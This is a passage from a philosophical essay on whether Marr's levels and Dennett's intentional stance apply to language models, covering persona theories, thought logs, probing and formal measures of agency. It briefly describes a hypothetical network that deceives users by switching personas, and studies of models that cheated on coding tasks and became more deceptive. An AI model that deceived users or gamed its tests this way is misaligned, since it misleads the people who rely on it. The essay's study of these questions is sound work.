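In their most useful example, which is hypothetical, a network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about events up to 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The network might learn a version of Alice who lies. Or it might learn to write as Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In that case neither character lies, but the system as a whole deceives the user. An observer who studied only the characters would miss the deception, while one who took the intentional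 stance towards the whole system would be more likely to notice it.

Like some Bayesian explanations, the persona account can also be hard to disprove. Language models make mistakes that people rarely make, such as stating that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Marks and colleagues attribute these to the limits of the model as the character's author, as when a novelist who has the boiling point of water wrong gives a chemist a false line. This is plausible, but if humanlike behaviour is evidence for the character and odd behaviour is only bad writing, very little could count against the theory. The one piece of counterevidence they name is text that serves some purpose other than portraying the character, as if a novelist had hidden a coded message in the digits of the dialogue.

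### Reading beliefs from the inside

The philosopher David Chalmers wants to find beliefs and goals in the network's internals. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he argues that knowing which concepts are active is not enough. If a system is representing "kill" and "humans", it matters whether the whole thought is "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". The system's attitude to the thought also matters, because believing that a war has started is very different from having war as a goal.

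He proposes a "thought log", a running record of a system's attitudes. For a chess program, it might list the goal of winning, then a judgement with probability 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. A belief not currently in use would be in the weights, while a current judgement would be in the activations.

Chalmers places Dennett among philosophers who interpret a system mainly from its behaviour. He prefers the approach of David Lewis, who in 1974 imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and having to work out what Karl believes, desires and means. For a neural network, Chalmers would start from the weights, activations, inputs, outputs, training history and relevant facts about the environment. Researchers have nearly all of this information, but they lack a complete theory of how such facts determine what a system believes.

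Existing theories of representation mostly rely on two ideas. One is that a state represents whatever it carries information about, and the other is that it represents whatever it leads the system to act on. Probing tests the first idea. Because a probe can find information that the network never uses, researchers often add an intervention to test the second.

The best example in Chalmers's paper combines both. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network to play Othello, then trained probes to read from its activations which pieces were on which squares. When they changed the activations that stood for a black piece on a square to stand for a white one, the network made moves that suited a white piece there. Feng and colleagues (2024) took a step towards longer logs. They used one probe to find names, another to find countries, and a third to match names to countries, giving results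 such as "Greg lives in Italy".

Most probes can only look for facts that the researcher has thought of, and Feng and colleagues' method is still limited to a few kinds of fact. Chalmers also discusses experiments that edit a fact inside a model, such as changing the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome. The edited model advises people who want to see the tower to fly to Rome, but it doesn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "Eiffel Tower". Someone who believed the tower was in Rome would do both.

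Describing a network by its beliefs and goals would easily pass the first test if thought logs worked, since "it intends to win" covers moves in many positions. The Othello intervention is good evidence on the second test, but only for something like a belief. Chalmers notes that research has so far paid little attention to attitudes other than belief and knowledge.

Personas cause a further problem for thought logs. Marks and colleagues had a network continue a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To write the next line, the network has to represent David's ambition. A probe might find this goal in the activations, but logging it as a goal of the network or of the Assistant would be a mistake. Each log entry would need to specify whose attitude it is, and the probes that Chalmers describes were not built to identify this.

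### Words a model is ready to say

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) looked for something narrower than beliefs, namely the representations that a model could put into words if asked. For each token in the vocabulary, they calculated the direction of change in the activations that, on average over 1,000 prompts, would make the model more likely to write that token now or later. The tokens whose directions are most active at a given moment form a short list of words that the model is disposed to say.

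Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The word "spider" is not in the prompt or the answer, but the model's direction for it is active in the middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced that direction with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. On 50 similar prompts, swaps like this changed the answer as expected in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

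Other tasks did not depend on these directions. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while it read the question.

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Say "hello" in that language | Hola | Bonjour |
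| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Check whether an inserted French sentence changes the language | Yes | Yes |

The same pattern appeared in eight passages. This is a problem for anyone who takes the intentional stance towards Claude, because an agent who believes that a passage is in French should not continue it in Spanish. Dennett's distinction between personal and subpersonal explanation handles this better. We would normally cite a belief to explain the answers that depend on the swapped direction, while continuing the text is more like keeping one's balance.

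The division between what a model can report and what it only uses is a promising candidate for a level because it applies to many tasks. It also predicts the effects of interventions, although not always. In a test of 16 questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the standard swap worked in 76 of 192 trials. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The method is also limited to finding concepts that a single token can name.

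Like most probes, the method finds concepts but not attitudes. The direction for "spider" doesn't show whether the model judges that the animal is a spider or is only considering it. One experiment comes closer to finding an intention. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude that its last choice had made it happy or sad, then asked it to choose again. Words for repeating were active in the first case and words for switching in the second. Swapping them reversed the choice in both cases.

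After assistant training, the list of words active while Claude reads a user's message also includes reactions, such as concern for safety, that belong to the character about to reply. When Claude plays someone else, the word "fictional" tends to appear. This suggests that the network keeps some track of who is speaking, which a thought log would need to do.

### Only the intentional stance with a new target?

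A follower of Dennett could reply that the persona account doesn't need a new level, because it takes the intentional stance towards the character rather than the network. The model with the archaic bird names fits this reply well. An observer who assumes that the character lives in the nineteenth century can easily predict what it will say about the number of states.

The reply is right about what happens once the character is known, but choosing the character is a separate problem. Asking what an assistant ought to believe and want, as Dennett advises, would not lead anyone to predict that training it on bad car advice makes it admire dictators. That connection comes from the kinds of people who appear in text, not from rationality, so changing the text should change the connection. Marks and colleagues cite Tice and colleagues (2026), who added descriptions of AIs behaving badly to a model's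 early training text and got an assistant that behaved worse. Descriptions of AIs behaving well had the opposite effect. This prediction comes from Marr's question about the environment, which the intentional stance leaves out.

Evidence from inside the network could also count against the reply if it predicted behaviour that an observer of the character would miss. Wang and colleagues found some evidence of this kind. When only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, the toxic persona latent was already more active, although the model gave no misaligned answers on their test. The latent was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding problems, which scored zero for misalignment on the main test but was more deceptive on others. This evidence is limited because they had picked out the latent by studying models that were already misaligned. It would be more convincing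 if researchers chose a feature first, used it to forecast a new model's behaviour, and forecast it more accurately than people who had read many of that model's answers.

Other evidence would count against the persona account itself. Marks and colleagues expect that much more training by reward could produce goals that don't belong to any character, though they saw no sign during 2025 that their account was becoming a worse guide. To test for this, one could repeat the coin experiment on successive models, with the network writing as characters who would welcome tails. If the network still favoured heads, and more strongly with each model, it would make more sense to take the intentional stance towards the network than towards the Assistant.

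## Are levels and stances in the network or in the observer?

Levels and stances both depend on the observer and the system. The observer chooses a question, and the system mostly determines the answer, though formal versions of the intentional stance show that the observer's choices can affect it too. Marr's levels are ways of studying a system, and Dennett thinks that a stance works only when the system's behaviour contains a pattern for the observer to find. People often misdescribe both schemes by saying that a stance is a strategy an observer adopts, while a level is a feature of the system. On that view, it would be up to us whether to treat a language model as an agent, but not which algorithm it runs.

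### Levels of analysis

A transformer consists of layers, and each layer contains attention heads and neurons. These are levels of organisation, where a whole is at a higher level than its parts. Marr's levels are instead levels of analysis, as Bechtel and Shagrir argue, so one can ask all three of his questions about a single attention head.

Kersten and colleagues compare theories of levels by asking what the levels apply to (things in the world or descriptions of them) and what researchers use them for. They put Marr at the "epistemic" end on both questions, because his levels are kinds of description and are used as tools of inquiry. Newell is at the "ontic" end. He called a system level "a property of nature" and expected levels to differ in timing, since larger components take longer to operate. Pylyshyn is in between, because his levels are vocabularies but he uses them to make claims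 about how the mind is organised.

Marr is at the epistemic end, but a description at one of his levels can still be false for every observer. For example, "it adds modulo 113" is false of a network that adds modulo 59. But the observer must decide how much error to tolerate. McClamrock points out that an adding machine that goes wrong only above some enormous number is an adder for most purposes, while one that goes wrong above 7 probably isn't. He doubts there is a general rule for how closely a machine must match the function it is said to compute.

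The observer's idea of what a system is for also affects which details seem important. Someone who thought the heart was a noisemaker would study the resonant frequencies of its chambers. Someone who thought a computer was a radio transmitter would measure its clock signal and ignore the difference between 0 and 1.

### One mechanism, described more or less fully

Mechanist philosophers such as Bechtel explain a phenomenon by finding the parts that produce it, what each part does, and how the parts are organised. Kersten and colleagues describe the example of sodium crossing a cell membrane. The sodium and the membrane differ greatly in size, but they are at the same level because both have a role in this mechanism. The parts of either one are at a lower level, but only within this mechanism. By this account, it makes no sense to ask whether an attention head in one network is at a higher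 level than a neuron in an unrelated one. Wright and Bechtel call such levels real, because they concern actual components, but also "perspectival", because they depend on which activity the investigator is studying.

Mechanists have also criticised Marr's top two levels. Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver (2011) called them sketches of "elliptical or incomplete mechanistic explanations", which researchers should later fill in. On this view, "it finds the subject and picks the verb to match" is an unfinished description of a language model. Adding the attention heads and neurons completes that explanation rather than moving to another level.

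Bechtel and Shagrir reply that some of what an explanation needs is in how the parts are organised, not in the parts themselves. Brain networks, for example, often contain a hub region with two-way connections to two other regions. Models show that this arrangement helps distant regions fire in step, whatever the regions are made of.

The mechanists are right about much of the algorithmic level, because a learned algorithm is a less detailed description of what weights and activations do. Their criticism is weaker against Marr's question of why a system computes what it does. The CoinRun agent runs to the right because the coin was always on the right during training, and a complete list of the agent's weights would not include this fact about its training.

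### Real patterns

Dennett used to describe beliefs as if they were the observer's inventions. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, quotes his early remark that they are "idealized fictions" for predicting action. Dennett imagined two robots that copy a woman called Mary. One, Ruth, has internal processes that closely match Mary's. The other, Sally, gives the same outputs as Ruth but computes them differently. Ascribing Mary's beliefs to either robot predicts its actions equally well, so for Dennett the ascription implies nothing about how the robot works inside.

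In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett gave the observer a smaller role. His example is a set of pictures of the same bar code with different amounts of random noise. Each picture has 900 dots, and without noise it would be ten identical rows that alternate between ten black dots and ten white ones. A bit map, which lists the colour of every dot, takes 900 bits. Someone who noticed the stripes could describe them in a few dozen bits and then list the dots that noise had changed.

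The length of the second description depends on how one lists the changed dots. Giving their positions takes 10 bits per dot, since 10 bits can distinguish 1,024 positions. A shorter method is to number every possible set of changed dots and give the number of the right set. For 90 changed dots there are about 2<sup>418</sup> possible sets, so this takes 418 bits instead of 900. The table allows 50 bits for describing the stripes and saying how many dots changed.

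| Dots changed by noise | Bit map | Stripes, plus each position | Stripes, plus the number of the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (1%) | 900 bits | 140 bits | 120 bits |
| 90 (10%) | 900 bits | 950 bits | 468 bits |
| 225 (25%) | 900 bits | 2,300 bits | 775 bits |
| 450 (50%) | 900 bits | 4,550 bits | 945 bits |

For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, whether or not anyone has found that description. If 10% of the pixels in a striped image are flipped, an observer who describes the image by listing the positions of the flipped pixels saves nothing, and might wrongly conclude that there is no pattern, even though a shorter description exists. With 50% noise the stripes are gone, and no observer can recover them by changing stance.

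But the same data can fit more than one pattern. Dennett imagines two observers looking at the same dots. One sees a simple pattern with a lot of noise, and the other sees a more complicated pattern with less noise. Both can make money betting on the next dots. He thinks both patterns are real and that there may be no further fact about which observer is right.

The same count of bits works for desires. The CoinRun agent got the coin in 59% of Armstrong and colleagues' 50,000 test levels, where the coin was placed at random. Listing its successes and failures takes 50,000 bits. Predicting that the agent wants the coin, and so will always get it, is wrong in 41% of levels. Correcting those errors takes about 48,800 bits, so attributing the desire saves about 2%. On the training levels, where the agent reliably reached the coin, it would have saved nearly all the bits.

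### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this kind of comparison into a probability. They describe a system either as a device, which follows a rule for responding to its inputs, or as an agent, which has a goal and usually takes the best action for reaching it. The observer starts with even odds. Bayes' rule then gives

*P*(agent) = *M*<sub>agent</sub> / (*M*<sub>agent</sub> + *M*<sub>device</sub>)

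where each *M* is the average probability of the observed behaviour under all descriptions of that kind, weighted by how plausible each was beforehand. Langosco and colleagues' formal test for goal misgeneralisation uses the same idea.

They tried it on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. A device chooses its move based on the kind of square in front of it and its previous move. An agent wants to reach one of the balloons. The costs in the table are −log *M*, so a lower cost means a better description. The probabilities are calculated from the costs.

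| What the triangle does | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Almost 0 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 0.999 |
| Takes 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | Almost 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | 0.08 |
| Heads for one balloon, then another, if agents may change goals | 64.5 | 30.3 | Almost 1 |
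| The same path, if agents may not change goals | 64.5 | 92.1 | Almost 0 |

The triangle takes the same path in the last two rows, but an observer who allows for changes of mind will call it an agent, and one who doesn't will call it a device. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence on the observer, calling the probability subjective and saying that it reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge.

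The distinction between agents and devices also depends on computing power. If a device can be any computer program, it can be a planner with a goal written into it, so describing an agent as a device takes at most a fixed number of extra bits, however complicated the agent's behaviour is. Penalizing devices for computing time restores the distinction, but the agent description has no penalty for planning, so almost everything may start to look like an agent. One suggested correction is to double the penalty on the length of a goal.

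Their example closest to a modern trained network is AlphaGo's policy network, which can choose good Go moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be a long list of weights, whereas "it wants to win" is very short. They compare the goal only with the raw mechanism and leave out the design stance, which makes the agent description look better than it should. For the network that adds modulo 113, the design-stance description "it adds by rotation at five frequencies" is also very short, and it predicts which wrong answers the network will score almost as highly as the right one.

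### A goal for every system

An observer who may ascribe any goal can describe anything as an agent. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) prove a result of this kind in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They assume that the observer knows how a system would respond to every sequence of inputs, which is unrealistic for an animal but not for a network whose weights are available. The observer then imagines an environment that the system might believe it is in and an event that counts as success. The observer may ascribe this belief and goal to the system if its behaviour maximises the chance that success occurs at least once in that environment.

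Every system has some permissible ascription, though it may be trivial. If a system always responds in the same way to the same inputs, there is even an ascription under which its behaviour is uniquely optimal. The observer supposes the system believes that any departure from its actual behaviour would permanently ruin its chances of success. Under this ascription, a thermostat believes that failing even once to switch on the heating below 20 degrees would have that effect.

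A system with unlimited memory never needs to act randomly to get the highest chance of success. If tossing a coin between actions A and B gives the highest chance, then always choosing A must do just as well, because the coin toss's chance is the average of the two and neither action can beat it. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) show in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* that a system with limited memory can do better by acting randomly. In a simple example, a driver must take the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether he has already passed one. If he always turns off, he takes the first exit, and if he never does, he misses both. If he turns off with probability one half at each exit, he succeeds a quarter of the time, which is the best he can do.

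The ascribed beliefs can also differ from those an onlooker would recommend. Suppose an agent's first move succeeds nine times out of ten. After a success it is in room X, where button A would bring another success. After a failure it is in room Y, where only button B works. It can't tell the rooms apart. It needs to succeed only once, so it should press B, because A works only in room X, where it has already succeeded. An observer who updates the ascribed beliefs to fit this behaviour will describe the agent as certain that it is in room Y, although room X is nine times as likely. McGregor and colleagues call this value-laden filtering, because the observer updates the beliefs as if the agent had not yet achieved its goal.

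McGregor and colleagues take their theorem as a challenge to Orseau and colleagues, since it implies that being optimal for some goal doesn't distinguish a special class of systems. The challenge succeeds against anyone who hopes to discover agents just by finding a goal that fits. It is less damaging to a method that penalizes long goals, because stating the thermostat's trivial goal requires listing everything the thermostat does, which in Dennett's terms saves no bits. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't determine which ascriptions are better or more natural, and they suspect that limits on a system's resources might help decide.

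### Measuring goal-directedness

Another way to rule out trivial goals is to restrict what the goals can be about. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a goal defined over chosen variables, such as whether a mouse gets some cheese. Everitt and colleagues instead measured how fully a model uses its abilities in pursuit of a given goal.

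Suppose the cheese is to the left or right with equal probability, and the mouse goes towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it −1. The model of a mouse that wants cheese makes the probability of each move proportional to

exp(β × expected value of the move)

where β is how reliably it pursues the cheese. At β = 0 the moves are random, and as β grows the better move becomes certain. The value that best fits this mouse is log 2, about 0.69, which gives the right move a probability of 0.8. The average log probability of its actual moves is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's score. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two moves. So does one that always runs away from the cheese, because the measure doesn't distinguish pursuing something from avoiding it.

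Doubling the value assigned to a goal doesn't change the goal-directedness score, and a system can't be goal-directed towards something it can't influence. Easier goals give lower scores. The researchers trained agents to reach a region in a small grid with a cliff along one edge. When they enlarged the region from one square to four, the best policy's score for that goal fell, because more policies would now do well, so doing well was weaker evidence of trying.

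The observer still chooses the variables, and that choice can determine the result. A system that responds in a fixed way is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, for much the same reason that every such system has a goal in the theorem above. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would not be very insightful. An observer who leaves out the variable that matters may also get a misleadingly low score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore interpret a score as the evidence that the chosen variables provide, and a low score doesn't show that a system has no goals.

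The measure also does not reliably distinguish ends from means. If an agent's actions affect next week only through their effects on tomorrow, the agent will appear at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow as towards next week. The score also describes behaviour only in the situations tested, so on CoinRun's training levels it could not distinguish the goal of getting the coin from the goal of reaching the end of the level. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions, or knowing the algorithm a network has learned, might eventually do better.

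### Would it act differently if the world changed?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses interventions to define agents. By this definition, an agent is a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

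Their mouse is on ice, so it goes where it chooses only 75% of the time and slips the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.3. If the ice changed so that the mouse slipped 75% of the time, choosing left would be better. The researchers change the ice or the position of the cheese, let the mouse learn about the change, and record whether its rule for choosing changes. Repeating this for every variable shows which variables are decisions and which are the goals those decisions serve. Unlike Orseau and colleagues' method, this one can classify a system that makes only a single yes-or-no choice, which is too little behaviour to compress.

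By this test, a thermostat isn't an agent, because if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still turn the cooler on whenever the room was cold. The thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because the designers would have built it differently for a cooler. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues count the process of training a network by reinforcement as an agent, but in general not the trained network, whose weights no longer change. Language models are harder to classify because they can respond to a prompt that describes new consequences of their actions, so some may adapt enough to pass the test while their weights stay fixed.

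This definition leaves less to the observer, since we can test by experiment whether a system adapts. But the observer still decides what counts as part of the system and how finely to divide it. Kenton and colleagues analyse an actor and a critic like those in CoinRun. When they include every variable, they find two agents, an actor that aims for high ratings from the critic and a critic that aims to match its ratings to the reward. When they include fewer variables, they find one agent that aims for the reward. They consider both descriptions accurate.

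### Do the levels earn their place?

If Marr's levels are tools for studying a system, they can be unhelpful but not false. The computational neuroscientists Máté Lengyel and Jonathan Pillow debated whether the levels are useful at a Cambridge event on Marr's legacy, with Lengyel defending them. In *Marr's three levels of analysis are not useful*, Pillow (2024) writes that he grew up revering the levels but changed his mind.

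Pillow mainly objects that Marr favoured the computational level and told researchers to start there. Starting there has worked for easy problems. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed that the brain locates a sound by delaying the signals from the two ears until they match, long before anyone found such circuits. But object recognition is much harder, and Marr's own theories of it led to dead ends in computer vision and were overtaken by networks trained on large datasets. Neuroscientists also found grid cells, which help animals keep track of their position, by recording from the brain, without a computational theory that predicted them.

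Pillow also doubts that the levels separate cleanly. A computer scientist can discuss a sorting algorithm without mentioning the machine that runs it, but in a neural network the architecture and learning rule often determine what the network can compute. He thinks one could put recurrent neural networks, which feed their activations back in at the next step, on any of the three levels. He finds it more useful to distinguish descriptive models, which summarise data, from normative ones, which specify the best solution to a task. He would keep the levels as one idea among others, but not as the default framework for neuroscience.

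Bechtel and Shagrir argue for keeping all three levels, because an answer at one level narrows the search at the others. Facts about the environment limit which algorithms could work. Knowing the algorithm helps researchers work out what parts to look for, and knowing the parts rules out algorithms those parts couldn't run. Bechtel and Shagrir also accept that our intuitive idea of a system's task may be wrong, so the computational level needs experiments too.

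Trained networks support Pillow's view on the order of work. Nanda and colleagues found the rotation method by examining a network's weights and activations, and a theory of addition would not have led them to it. McCoy and colleagues' predictions about shift ciphers are among the exceptions. The failure of Marr's theory of vision is weaker evidence, since a researcher can ask the right question and give the wrong answer.

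Pillow's point about recurrent networks shows that a network doesn't belong to any one level. One should expect this of levels of analysis, because researchers can ask all three of Marr's questions about the same recurrent network. Pillow's own distinction doesn't sort everything neatly either, because Wurgaft and colleagues' account of in-context learning is normative but has constants that they fitted to the data.
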